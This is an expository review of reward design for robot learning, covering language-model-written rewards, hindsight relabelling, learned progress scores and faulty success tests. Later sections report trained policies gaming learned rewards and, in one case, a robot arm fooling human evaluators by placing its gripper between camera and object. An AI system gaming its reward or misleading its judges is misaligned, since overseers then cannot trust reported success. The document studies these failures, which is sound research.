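On all five tasks, the population did better than eight separate PPO runs with the same total computation. In single-arm reorientation, none of the separate runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. In the two-armed version, the best policy in the population had almost 40 successes in a row out of a possible 50. A population of 32 policies, each trained for twice as long, passed 42 successes in a row on the single-arm task.

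How much of this came from better reward weights is less clear. Petrenko and colleagues print the final values for the best policy in one two-armed run:

| Reward term | Starting weight | Final weight | Change relative to success bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the object | 50 | 74.8 | +13% |
| Lifting | 20 | 22.1 | −16% |
| Bonus for having lifted it | 300 | 414.4 | +4% |
| Approaching the target | 200 | 263.5 | 0% |
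| Success bonus | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | |

The training code rescales rewards, so the ratios between weights matter much more than their size. Those ratios hardly changed, but PPO's clipping range rose from 0.1 to 0.26. Most of the benefit in this run probably came from abandoning weak policies and changing PPO's settings. Evolving everything except the reward weights would test this, but Petrenko and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

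### Letting a language model write the code

Population-based training can change a weight but cannot add a missing term or correct a wrong sign. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave that job to a language model, GPT-4. The method runs as follows:

1. The language model receives a short description of the task and the code that defines the robot's observations, without the benchmark's own reward.
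2. It writes 16 different reward functions in Python, and each one has to report the value of every term separately.
3. PPO trains one policy on each reward that runs without errors.
4. A separate task score, such as the success rate, ranks the policies.
5. A program summarises the winner's training in text, listing the score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals.
6. The language model reads the winning code and this summary, along with some general advice (a term that never changes, for example, may need rescaling or removing), and writes 16 new versions.

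Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so the final reward is the best of up to 400 candidates. They then trained five new policies on it to measure its performance. When the language model received only the task score, without the training summary, average performance on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one printed example of this process, the first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version corrected the sign. It also subtracted a penalty for spinning the object, which is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to 0.2 just above that, and then shrinks to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The penalty was presumably meant to discourage fast spins, but it barely reduces the reward for them. The outer loop tests only the policy's score, so a term like this can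 remain as long as it doesn't lower that score.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. These 24 tasks are 83% of the total. The abstract describes this as the share on which Eureka outperformed human experts, but the count appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52%, after limiting the influence of a few very high scores. On Bi-DexHands, Eureka's rewards also led to higher average success than training on the success signal alone. In a harder test, a simulated Shadow Hand first learned to turn a pen to random orientations, then practised a fixed sequence of orientations with the same reward. It learned to spin the pen for many cycles, while a policy trained on the sequence from the start could not complete a single cycle.

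The comparison with human rewards was unequal in both directions. The benchmarks' PPO settings were tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka's rewards were the best of hundreds, while the human rewards had no search. On several Bi-DexHands tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the human reward, and the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka. The search therefore seems to improve rewards a lot, whether a human or a language model writes the first version.

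### Newer models and search methods

Eureka is now used mainly as a baseline. Each round builds only on the previous round's best reward, so one bad round can lose earlier progress. Later methods keep more of the earlier rewards. REvolve (2025) maintains a population of them. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the attempts in a tree and chooses which branch to extend by balancing high scores against how rarely each branch has been tried. Because early scores are often zero, the language model also rates how promising each reward looks. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards and prompts the language model to write an unusual new reward, cautiously repair the best one, or combine two good ones.

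Both papers reran the older methods with the same language model and the same limit of 80 candidates. The table gives consecutive successes for the two cube-turning tasks and the success rate for the drawer:

| Experiments by | Reward | Allegro Hand | Shadow Hand | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Success signal alone | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Human | 11.4 | 8.6 | 0.11 |
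| | Eureka | 22.6 | 12.3 | 0.52 |
| | RF-Agent | 24.0 | 14.1 | 0.79 |
| Chang and colleagues, with Qwen3-Max | Success signal alone | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| | Human | 11.4 | 6.9 | 0.12 |
| | Eureka | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.38 |
| | RF-Agent | 20.4 | 8.0 | 0.82 |
| | R²E | 23.4 | 9.0 | 1.00 |

On the Allegro Hand, every search roughly doubled the human reward's score. The Shadow Hand results are less consistent. With Qwen3-Max, Eureka scored below the human reward, and RF-Agent scored much lower than it had with GPT-4o. The human reward also scored lower in the second set of experiments, so differences in training or measurement may explain part of the gap, and only comparisons within the same set are reliable.

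A weaker language model hurts Eureka most. With GPT-4o-mini, its drawer score fell from 0.52 to 0.01. On Bi-DexHands, Gao and colleagues used only this smaller model and allowed 512 candidates. Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of human performance on stacking blocks, removing a bottle cap and placing an object in a bucket, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards. With the smaller model, RF-Agent still fell short of the human reward on one Isaac Gym task, making a four-legged robot run.

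The averages in these papers depend heavily on the drawer task. Chang and colleagues report an average score of 2.49 for R²E on six Isaac Gym tasks, on a scale where 0 is the success signal alone and 1 is the human reward. R²E scores 8.1 on the drawer task because the human reward opens the drawer only about 12% of the time. Without that task, the average is 1.36. The weak baseline may also explain why five of the twelve students beat the benchmark's drawer reward so easily.

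Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search. On the task of pulling a pen and its cap apart, success rose with every increase:

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 60% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 75% |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 65% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 90% |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 92% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 95% |

Five rounds of eight candidate rewards beat three rounds of 16, despite using fewer candidates in total. The order was the same on the Allegro Hand. Revising a reward after seeing the results seems to help more than writing more first drafts.

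### Does the search overfit the score?

A search that uses the same score hundreds of times will favour candidate rewards that got lucky. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. If 80 equally good rewards each led to 50% success on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs, the best of the 80 would appear to reach about 74%. New runs with that reward would still average 50%.

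In the grid experiments of Booth and colleagues, for example, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C over ten training runs, a gap large enough for them to single it out. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but the gap shrank by almost half.

Ma et al., Gao et al. and Chang et al. all retrain the winning reward five times, which removes most of this luck from the published scores. But one unlucky run during the search can still eliminate the best reward. Retraining the five leading candidates three times each before choosing would reduce that risk and add only 15 runs to a search of 80.

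Eureka's final scores still partly reflect luck, because each run's score is the highest from ten checkpoints. This rule applies to every method, but it favours policies whose success fluctuates during training. Ma and colleagues observe that Eureka's average training curves are less smooth than those of the human rewards, so the rule may have helped Eureka slightly. Reporting the last checkpoint's score as well would show whether it did.

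Repeating training with the same setup cannot show whether a reward works well only in that setup. Eureka selects and tests its rewards with the same PPO settings for each task, and given the grid results, there is little reason to assume that the selected reward would also be best for another algorithm. Testing it with a second algorithm, or with different friction and object weights, would be more informative than five more runs with the first algorithm.

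They also can't reveal a fault in the score itself, since the outer loop treats S as correct. In Eureka's appendix, the tests for opening a door outward and for closing one both require the handles to be less than half a metre apart. This is probably a misprint, because the benchmark code requires at least half a metre for opening. A search that used the printed test would have selected rewards for keeping the door shut.

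### The price of a trial

Each candidate reward needs its own training run. One Eureka search of 80 candidates takes up to a day on eight A100 GPUs, or at most 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. Five searches for one task can therefore take up to 960 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the 512 candidates that Gao and colleagues allow on Bi-DexHands would take up to about 1,200 GPU-hours. Gao and colleagues list this computing time as a limitation of Eureka, REvolve and their own method.

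Population-based training avoids training a policy from scratch for each candidate set of reward weights, because policies inherit partly trained networks. On the single-arm tasks, a population of eight takes about 240 GPU-hours on older V100s. The final reward weights may not work for a policy trained from scratch, because the policy they belong to learned under a series of other weights first.

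In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model makes a revision after a single trial, with no inner loop of reinforcement learning. This takes far less computation, but according to the paper, peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training. Dexterous manipulation has so far been one of those tasks.

### High scores and rough motion

A search that selects rewards by success does not favor keeping penalties on style, such as FrankaCabinet's penalty for hooking a finger behind the drawer handle. Eureka also never shows its language model the human-written rewards that contain these penalties.

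Ma and colleagues found that score and human preference conflicted for a simulated humanoid scored on running speed. The policy with the best score ran at 7.53 on the benchmark's scale. Another policy, trained with a reward that the language model revised after reading a person's comments on how the robot moved, ran at 5.58. After watching videos of both, 15 of 20 people preferred the slower policy, which had a steadier gait. If viewers had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

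In *DexPBT*, Petrenko and colleagues warn that their policies move robot arms at the limits of what the hardware can do and could damage real equipment. The evolved reward weights may have contributed to this. Population-based training did not adjust the weight on the joint-speed penalty, but the success bonus in the printed example rose by about a third, so the penalty for moving fast became smaller relative to the bonus.

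A Stanford course project studied this question using rewards that GPT-4o wrote for a simulated arm with a gripper. When the task was to slide an object to a target, a Eureka-style search raised success from 14% to 64%, but the rate of abrupt changes in action also rose, from 8.8% to 14.3%. On a pick-and-place task, the search raised success from 37% to 52% and made the motion smoother. A further change kept the policy close to one trained on success alone. This raised pick-and-place success to 93% but more than doubled the rate of abrupt changes. These results come from coursework on two gripper tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that motion can become either smoother or jerkier as success improves.

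The outer loop could select for smoothness too. It can use any measurement of a finished policy, including ones that would make poor training rewards, such as the highest joint speed in an episode. A designer could discard every candidate whose policy exceeds a speed limit and rank the rest by success. Eureka, RF-Agent and R²E rank candidates only by the benchmark's task score.

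## Can a robot learn without a hand-written shaped reward?

Eureka and its successors change who writes the shaped reward, but the robot still trains on one. Other methods don't need a written shaped reward. Some make success common enough for the policy to learn the task from the success signal, r, and others learn a dense reward from videos of robots. Both address the problem that an untrained policy learns little from r alone. In the 29-task comparison, training on r alone scored 0.17, against 0.98 for training on the shaped reward.

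### Relabelling a failure as a success

If a robot tries to turn a cube 90 degrees but stops at 30, its finger movements still show how to turn a cube 30 degrees. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses such failed attempts for training. The policy and the value function both receive the goal as an input. After each episode, the program stores every step with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the object did reach and recomputes the reward for that goal.

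Suppose three actions turn the cube to 10, 20 and then 30 degrees. The reward is 0 when the cube is within 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) of the goal and −1 otherwise.

| Step | Reward with the original goal, 90° | Reward with the new goal, 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | −1 | −1 |
| 10° to 20° | −1 | −1 |
| 20° to 30° | −1 | 0 |

The last step therefore enters the memory twice, once as "cube at 20°, goal 90°, reward −1" and once as "cube at 20°, goal 30°, reward 0", with the same action and the same next state. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so if the hand never reaches the original goal, every action has the same value, −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50. With the new goal, the three actions are worth −1.98, −1 and 0, assuming the cube then stays put. Because the goal is an input to the network, what the network learns about 30° can carry over to 40°, and eventually to 90°.

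Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which action the policy chooses but not how the cube responds. It requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by another policy, since a policy aiming for 30 degrees might have acted differently. DDPG can do this, but PPO needs fresh episodes from the policy it is training.

A toy problem shows how much relabelling can help. The program flips one switch at a time in a row of switches and receives a reward only when the row matches a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it with 50 switches, which have more than a quadrillion possible patterns.

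Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. In the lifting task, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, though the team later found this unnecessary if some targets lay on the table. Relabelling worked best when the new goal was a position that the object reached later in the same episode, and no other choice of goal came close to solving the sliding task.

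Training failed on all three tasks when a shaped reward replaced the success signal, with or without relabelling. This happened both with rewards for closeness to the target and with rewards for progress towards it. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because clumsy contact usually moved the box the wrong way and lowered the reward.

In a report a year later that shared seven authors with the earlier paper, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG with relabelling could also learn from dense rewards on very similar gripper tasks, although it did best with sparse ones. Without relabelling, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from. The advantage of sparse rewards therefore seems to depend on relabelling. One reason they suggest is that the value function for a sparse reward only has to separate successes from failures, while for a dense reward it has to reproduce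 a complicated function of distances and rotations.

The tests on the simulated Shadow Hand ran for 38 million steps, or about 18 days of simulated practice. Relabelling produced partly successful policies for the block, the egg and the pen, but did not fully solve the pen task, in which the pen easily falls off the hand or gets stuck between the fingers. Simulators that run on graphics cards have since removed much of the need to limit practice. Researchers still use the sparse-reward Shadow Hand tasks to test learning from a few demonstrations, for example in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025).

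Relabelling also has limits for robot hands. If the fingers never move the cube, the only goal the episode reached is the cube's starting orientation, so every action looks equally successful. Relabelling can also reward lucky outcomes. Plappert and colleagues describe an action that sends the system to a random state and ends the episode, which would look perfect in hindsight, though they had not noticed this problem in practice. Tossing the cube might be an example, since relabelling treats wherever it lands as the intended target.

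Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, offer something simpler that does work with PPO. They add random noise to every reward and reduce it as training goes on. The noise has nothing to do with the task, but it pushes the policy in arbitrary directions, so training tries a wider range of behaviour than it would if every reward were zero. They report better results for PPO with both sparse and dense rewards, on tasks that include a dexterous hand. I would expect the effect to weaken

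 when thousands of copies of a hand train at once, because independent noise largely averages out over a big batch.

### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Copying a person is a more direct way to reach the first success. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues introduced a method called DAPG and tested it on a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a person wearing a sensor glove records 25 demonstrations for each task, and the policy first learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, with an extra term that penalises straying from the demonstrations and counts for less as training continues. The four tasks were moving a ball, opening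 a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen in the hand.

Without demonstrations, the same kind of reinforcement learning solved these tasks only after a lot of manual reward shaping, and the resulting policies produced unnatural movements and were not robust. DAPG needed up to 30 times less experience than training from scratch with shaped rewards, and took under five hours per task. Its policies were also more robust and produced more human-like movements.

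Demonstrations help most near the situations they cover. The 2022 paper used DAPG to train a policy to move a ball that started within a strip 0.3 metres wide, and the policy succeeded more than 95% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69% when the ball started within a strip 0.5 metres wide. If the starting positions were evenly spread, the policy succeeded at most about 30% of the time outside the narrower strip.

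Even a policy that imitates poorly can succeed often enough to make r useful. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which can then be compared with the failures. For a policy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

Large pretrained policies now often supply that starting point, though mostly for arms with simple grippers. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations. On two new tasks with a real arm, it succeeded 5% and 10% of the time. A person then watched each training episode and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After 6,000 steps of training, the policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 75% of trials and opened a drawer in 90%. Each episode lasted at most 70 steps, so training took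 at least 86 episodes. A policy that stayed at 5% would have succeeded in about four of those 86, so training had very few successes to learn from at first. Each final rate comes from 20 trials, so the 75% result is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%.

The training algorithm, DSRL, helps explain why so little practice was enough. It leaves the pretrained network unchanged and learns only which random noise to feed into it, so the arm chooses among movements the network already produces. This makes the search much smaller but prevents DSRL from teaching a movement the network never makes.

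HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms, uses a classifier to label camera images as success or failure, so a person does not have to label every episode. An operator can take over when the arm goes wrong.

The same approach works with *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a test in *DenseReward*, DSRL trained one such model, π0, on a real arm with a two-finger gripper. The reward was −1 at every step until the task was complete, so it depended only on whether and how quickly the arm succeeded. After about 20 practice episodes on one task and 10 on the other, the arm stacked cups in six of ten trials and put a ball in a basket in four of ten.

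### How a model learns to score progress

The alternative to relying on r alone is to train a model to estimate from video how much of the task the robot has done. The simplest training label is elapsed time. In a successful video of 100 frames, frame 40 gets a score of 0.4.

Labelling progress by elapsed time works badly when the time a task takes varies. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, found that in videos of T-shirt folding, a fully flattened shirt could receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening had taken. They had people mark where each stage begins and ends, and set each stage's share of the progress score to its average share of the total time. In one of their datasets, grabbing the shirt and moving it to the centre take 5% each, flattening takes 25%, folding 55% and putting the shirt away 10%. A flattened shirt always scores 0.35, and a shirt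 halfway through folding scores 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.625. SARM's model first predicts the stage and then the progress within it.

Successful videos don't show what failure looks like, and a policy in training fails most of the time. RoboReward creates failures by changing the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which relabels failures as successes. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also created failures by cutting successful videos short. They trained models to score a whole episode from 1 to 5, and adding the artificial failures reduced the average error of their smaller model from 1.45 points to 0.85.

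*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses real failures, which are hard to label with a number because progress can rise and fall several times. Its model instead learns from pairs of videos, labelled only by which one did the task better. It also learns progress scores from successful videos, and learns to detect when a task is complete. The training data contain over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot.

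In experiments on scenes outside the training data, a model trained only on progress scores produced scores that had a 0.93 correlation with time on successful videos. But when it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, its rank correlation was only 0.31, meaning it put about 65% of pairs in the right order (ignoring ties). Training on comparisons and failed attempts raised this to 0.64, or about 82% of pairs, and barely changed the correlation on successful videos. A score that rises smoothly during a successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a model will make a good reward.

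All of these methods still rely on human judgement about what counts as progress. SARM's annotators follow a list of stages that somebody wrote, and RoboReward scores episodes against a written rubric. *Rewarding DINO* goes further and trains its model to rank camera images in the same order as Meta-World's hand-written rewards. The model can learn any mistakes in those rewards, although a designer might not have to write a new reward for a similar task.

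### Does a learned reward beat the success signal?

A learned reward may add little if the robot already has an accurate success signal and a reasonable starting policy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared rewards on three simulated gripper tasks, starting from a policy trained on demonstrations. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's success signal, while a learned yes-or-no signal did much worse. This seems to be because scoring a near miss 4 instead of 5 does less harm than scoring a failure 1 (success) instead of 0.

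Results on real arms with grippers are consistent with this:

| Task | Before training | Human yes-or-no reward | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | Not tested |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | Not tested |
| Put a bowl on a table | 20% | Not tested | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | Not tested | 20% | 70% |

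The first two rows come from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues, who used a smaller version of RoboReward. On the first two tasks, the human reward did better than RoboReward, which did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (10% and 45%), a general model for robotics. Robometer's results are impressive, but there was no human reward on the same tasks for comparison, so we can't tell whether its dense scores are better than accurate success labels.

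A dense reward has a clearer advantage in speed. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks where policies given only the success signal eventually succeed almost every time. Policies that also received the learned reward reached the same success rate with a quarter to a half of the experience.

*DenseReward* keeps the success signal and adds a learned score to it. To train the scoring model, its developers made a simulated arm fail on purpose. They switched off collision avoidance, shifted the grasp to one side so that the gripper closed on air, or twisted the arm so that it dropped the object it was carrying. In these episodes, the score rises until the mistake and then decays. The training set, which also includes recordings from other sources, has 26,579 episodes.

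In simulation, the robot performs five actions at a time, and after each group it receives

$$r + \frac{C}{T_{\max}}\,m,$$

where r is the simulator's success signal, m is the model's progress score between 0 and 1, C is the number of actions in a group and T_max is the longest an episode can last. An episode contains at most T_max/C groups, so the learned part can never add up to more than 1. Leaving discounting aside, every success therefore earns at least as much as any failure, however wrong the model is. Few of the hand-written rewards in the earlier sections have this property.

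The formula can still favour waiting if an episode ends at success. Suppose the limit is 300 actions. A robot that waits at a score of 0.9 then earns 0.015 per group. At a discount factor of 0.99 per group, delaying the success reward by one group lowers its value by only 0.01, so the robot earns more by waiting and finishing later. On real robots, *DenseReward* uses −1 + m instead. A robot waiting at a score of 0.9 then loses 0.1 per step, and even a mistaken score of 1 would only reduce that loss to zero.

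The results are less convincing than the design. In the simulated comparison mentioned earlier, the combined reward matched or beat the success signal alone. That comparison used π0 on LIBERO, a set of gripper tasks, with 500 trials for each saved policy. On the real arm, adding the learned score to DSRL raised success from six to eight out of ten at stacking cups, and from four to seven at putting the ball in the basket. If the learned score made no difference, a difference at least this large across the two tasks combined would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

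The model is also much less accurate on video of real robots, where its average error is 0.259, compared with 0.081 over the whole test set. If the true scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. In another test, a simulated arm tried out 28 small movements at each step and made the one with the highest predicted score. After 15 steps of about 5 cm in each direction, its closest approach to the object averaged 23 cm. This was better than the results with other models, but still too far away to pick anything up.

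### Can a policy game a learned reward?

A learned reward has no formula for a designer to check, and a policy can exploit its mistakes, just as Popov's arm did when it flipped the brick. The clearest example is the bowl task in the table above, where Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward frequently gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The training program treated that score as task completion, so it ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. The arm was gaming its reward, although using RoboReward to decide when to stop may have been an unfair test, since its developers designed it to score finished episodes. Liang and colleagues were also testing a competitor.

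Early in training, when successes are rare, even a small error rate in the model that scores attempts can be serious. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, and the model gives the top score to 90% of successes and 5% of failures, more than half of the top scores go to failures.

Chen, Yu and colleagues measured such errors on 36 attempts by a real two-armed robot to fold a T-shirt, 12 of which had failed completely. SARM identified all 12 failures. ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time and from videos played backwards, identified seven. VLC, which learns to give later frames higher scores, identified none. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and then put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high score.

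Tests like this probably understate the problem, because the policies in the videos had not learned to exploit the model's mistakes. *Rewarding DINO* also ranks images from expert attempts much more accurately than images from random ones, and a policy trained from scratch behaves almost randomly at first. A fairer test would train a policy on the learned reward and plot that reward against true success. *DenseReward* reports success rates and prediction errors but no test of this kind.

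How the score is used in training affects how much harm its errors can do. SARM mostly uses its scores to choose which parts of human demonstrations to imitate, giving full weight to parts where progress rises quickly and none to parts where it falls. With 200 hours of demonstrations, this raised success at folding a flattened shirt from 1 in 12 to 10 in 12, and from 0 to 8 in 12 when the shirt started crumpled. Weights based on ReWiND's scores raised success to only 6 in 12 and 3 in 12, respectively. A bad score can still select poor examples, but the robot only imitates people, so it can't learn new behaviour that scores well without doing the task.

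Another safeguard is to use the score as a potential, as *Rewarding DINO* does. The paper warns that the guarantee may not hold, because a camera image doesn't always show the full state. This seems too cautious, because the added rewards still cancel out no matter what the score is based on, so hidden objects would make the guidance worse without breaking the guarantee. The safeguard does depend on a correct success signal, and in Robometer's real-robot training, the same model supplied both the dense reward and the decision that the task was complete.

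### From grippers to hands

There is less evidence for multi-fingered hands, and it is older. Hindsight experience replay and DAPG both worked on simulated hands, but the real-robot results from RoboReward, Robometer, SARM and DenseReward all come from arms with simple grippers. Those arms also started with policies already trained on large collections of gripper demonstrations.

Turning a cube would also be harder to score from video. *DenseReward* divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, but a hand turning a cube may have to regrip it several times, and its fingers hide much of the cube from the camera. The task also requires more precision. The usual success tolerance is 0.1 radian, which is less than 6 degrees. If a progress score rose evenly from 0 at half a turn from the target to 1 at the target, *DenseReward*'s average error of 0.081 would correspond to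 about 15 degrees, and its error on real video to about 47.

In simulation, a program can read the cube's exact orientation, so a camera-based score does little except save the work of writing h. It would be more useful on a real hand, where the orientation is hard to measure.

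## Is the success signal itself the right objective?

The success signal, r, measures the outcome without specifying how the robot should achieve it. Its definition is usually short enough for anyone who knows the task to check, and a hand gets no reward from it for rocking a cube back and forth or waiting just outside the tolerance. These are good reasons to prefer r in most cases where it conflicts with the shaped reward, h. But a person also wrote r, and a policy trained on it learns whatever behavior satisfies it, even if that person intended something else.

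### Passing the test without doing the task

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the success tests of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and its test code, suggested situations where the two would disagree, and built them in the simulator. A second model then judged from rendered images, without seeing the code, whether the robot had done the task. This method found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two people examined every fault and confirmed them all.

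| Fault in the test | Example | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot lifts it | 17 | 0 |
| Extra condition | A digit 8 fails if it is half a turn round, though it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect measurement | An object counts as released while the gripper still holds it | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
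| Verdict too early | A stack of blocks counts while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

Song and colleagues then scored the attempts of existing policies with both the original tests and repaired ones. On RoboTwin 2.0, the repairs lowered the success rates of five policies by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Most of the loss came from a few tasks. In one, the robot has to press a bell, but the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm. One policy's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20%, and another's fell to zero. On RoboDojo, where nine of the 12 faults made a test reject valid attempts, success rates rose by up to 9.1 points on the 11 faulty tasks.

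The repairs didn't change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, which is reassuring for anyone who uses r only to compare them. Training on r is riskier, because an arm that learned from the faulty bell test would receive the full reward for stopping just above the bell, and further training wouldn't teach it to go lower.

Successes that don't last are more common than the table suggests. They account for only one of the 31 faults in RoboTwin 2.0, but for 50 of the 175 false successes in the five policies' attempts. In a typical case, the robot places a phone on a stand and the phone tips over within a second.

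The same error can occur in hand benchmarks. In ShadowHandOver, an object that flies straight through its target at 1 metre per second is within the 3 cm tolerance for 0.06 seconds, or three or four steps at 60 actions a second. That is long enough for the benchmark to record its one-time success. Training on r is less vulnerable to this error, because a caught object keeps producing reward.

A tolerance can also be too loose for the job. Suppose the hand has to turn a 5 cm cube so that it drops into a square slot. If the cube is misaligned by 0.4 radian, the looser of Isaac Gym's two tolerances, the slot has to be 6.6 cm wide. At the tighter tolerance, 0.1 radian, it still has to be 5.5 cm wide, so neither tolerance would do for a close-fitting part.

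A success test can correctly describe the simulated scene even when the simulator got the physics wrong. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the PhysX physics engine sometimes reported an overlap of about 2 cm between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two weren't touching. The engine then pushed them apart in a single step, which threw the object out at several metres per second. One policy failed 44 times on five container tasks, and 40 of those failures included such an event. The fault mostly hurts good policies, but 19 of the same policy's successes also included such an event. In some of these, a can probably flew out of its basket and landed back inside.

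### Deceiving the judge

A human judge could catch many of these errors without anyone writing a rule for them, but the policy might then learn to look successful to the judge even when it fails the task.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots this way. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each step a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

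$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

A lead of 1 therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. The policy trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, reports that a reward the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

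The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators had only a flat image and could not easily judge depth, so they mistook the false grasp for a real one. Their choices trained the reward model to score it highly, which reinforced the behavior. The false grasp was probably also easier to learn, since the gripper only had to reach the right line of sight.

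OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed only the evaluators' view, not the learning method. OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick occurred, so the case shows that a policy can mislead a human judge but not how common this is.

Many projects now use a vision-language model to judge whether a task succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) measured how often one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was wrong. They cut expert demonstrations into clips that ended at different points and asked the model whether the robot had finished the task. Their method, Demo2Reward, then used a second model to rewrite the instruction repeatedly, mainly to reduce false successes.

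| Task | Finished clips recognised, before and after | Unfinished clips judged finished, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

On the round nut, the model given the original instruction labelled 5.3% of failed attempts as successes. It labelled an even smaller share of the real successes correctly, so an unfinished attempt was more likely to earn a reward than a finished one. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on these labels, its predicted reward rose while its true success rate stayed at zero.

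The zeros in the last column are optimistic, because they come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting. Some of the new instructions also rely on details that have little to do with the task. One for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table. Even so, policies trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward raised success by about 20 percentage points over the original instruction, to roughly the level reached with a hand-written success test. That test checked only whether the end of the arm was within a few centimetres of a set position, so an arm that had dropped the lid on the way could have passed.

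*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could identify success and failure in 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Its metric is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and a false success is the more dangerous error in a reward. Cropping the video to the important region raised the best score to only 0.80. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, but *FailBench* has no attempts by multi-fingered hands, whose tasks depend heavily on contact.

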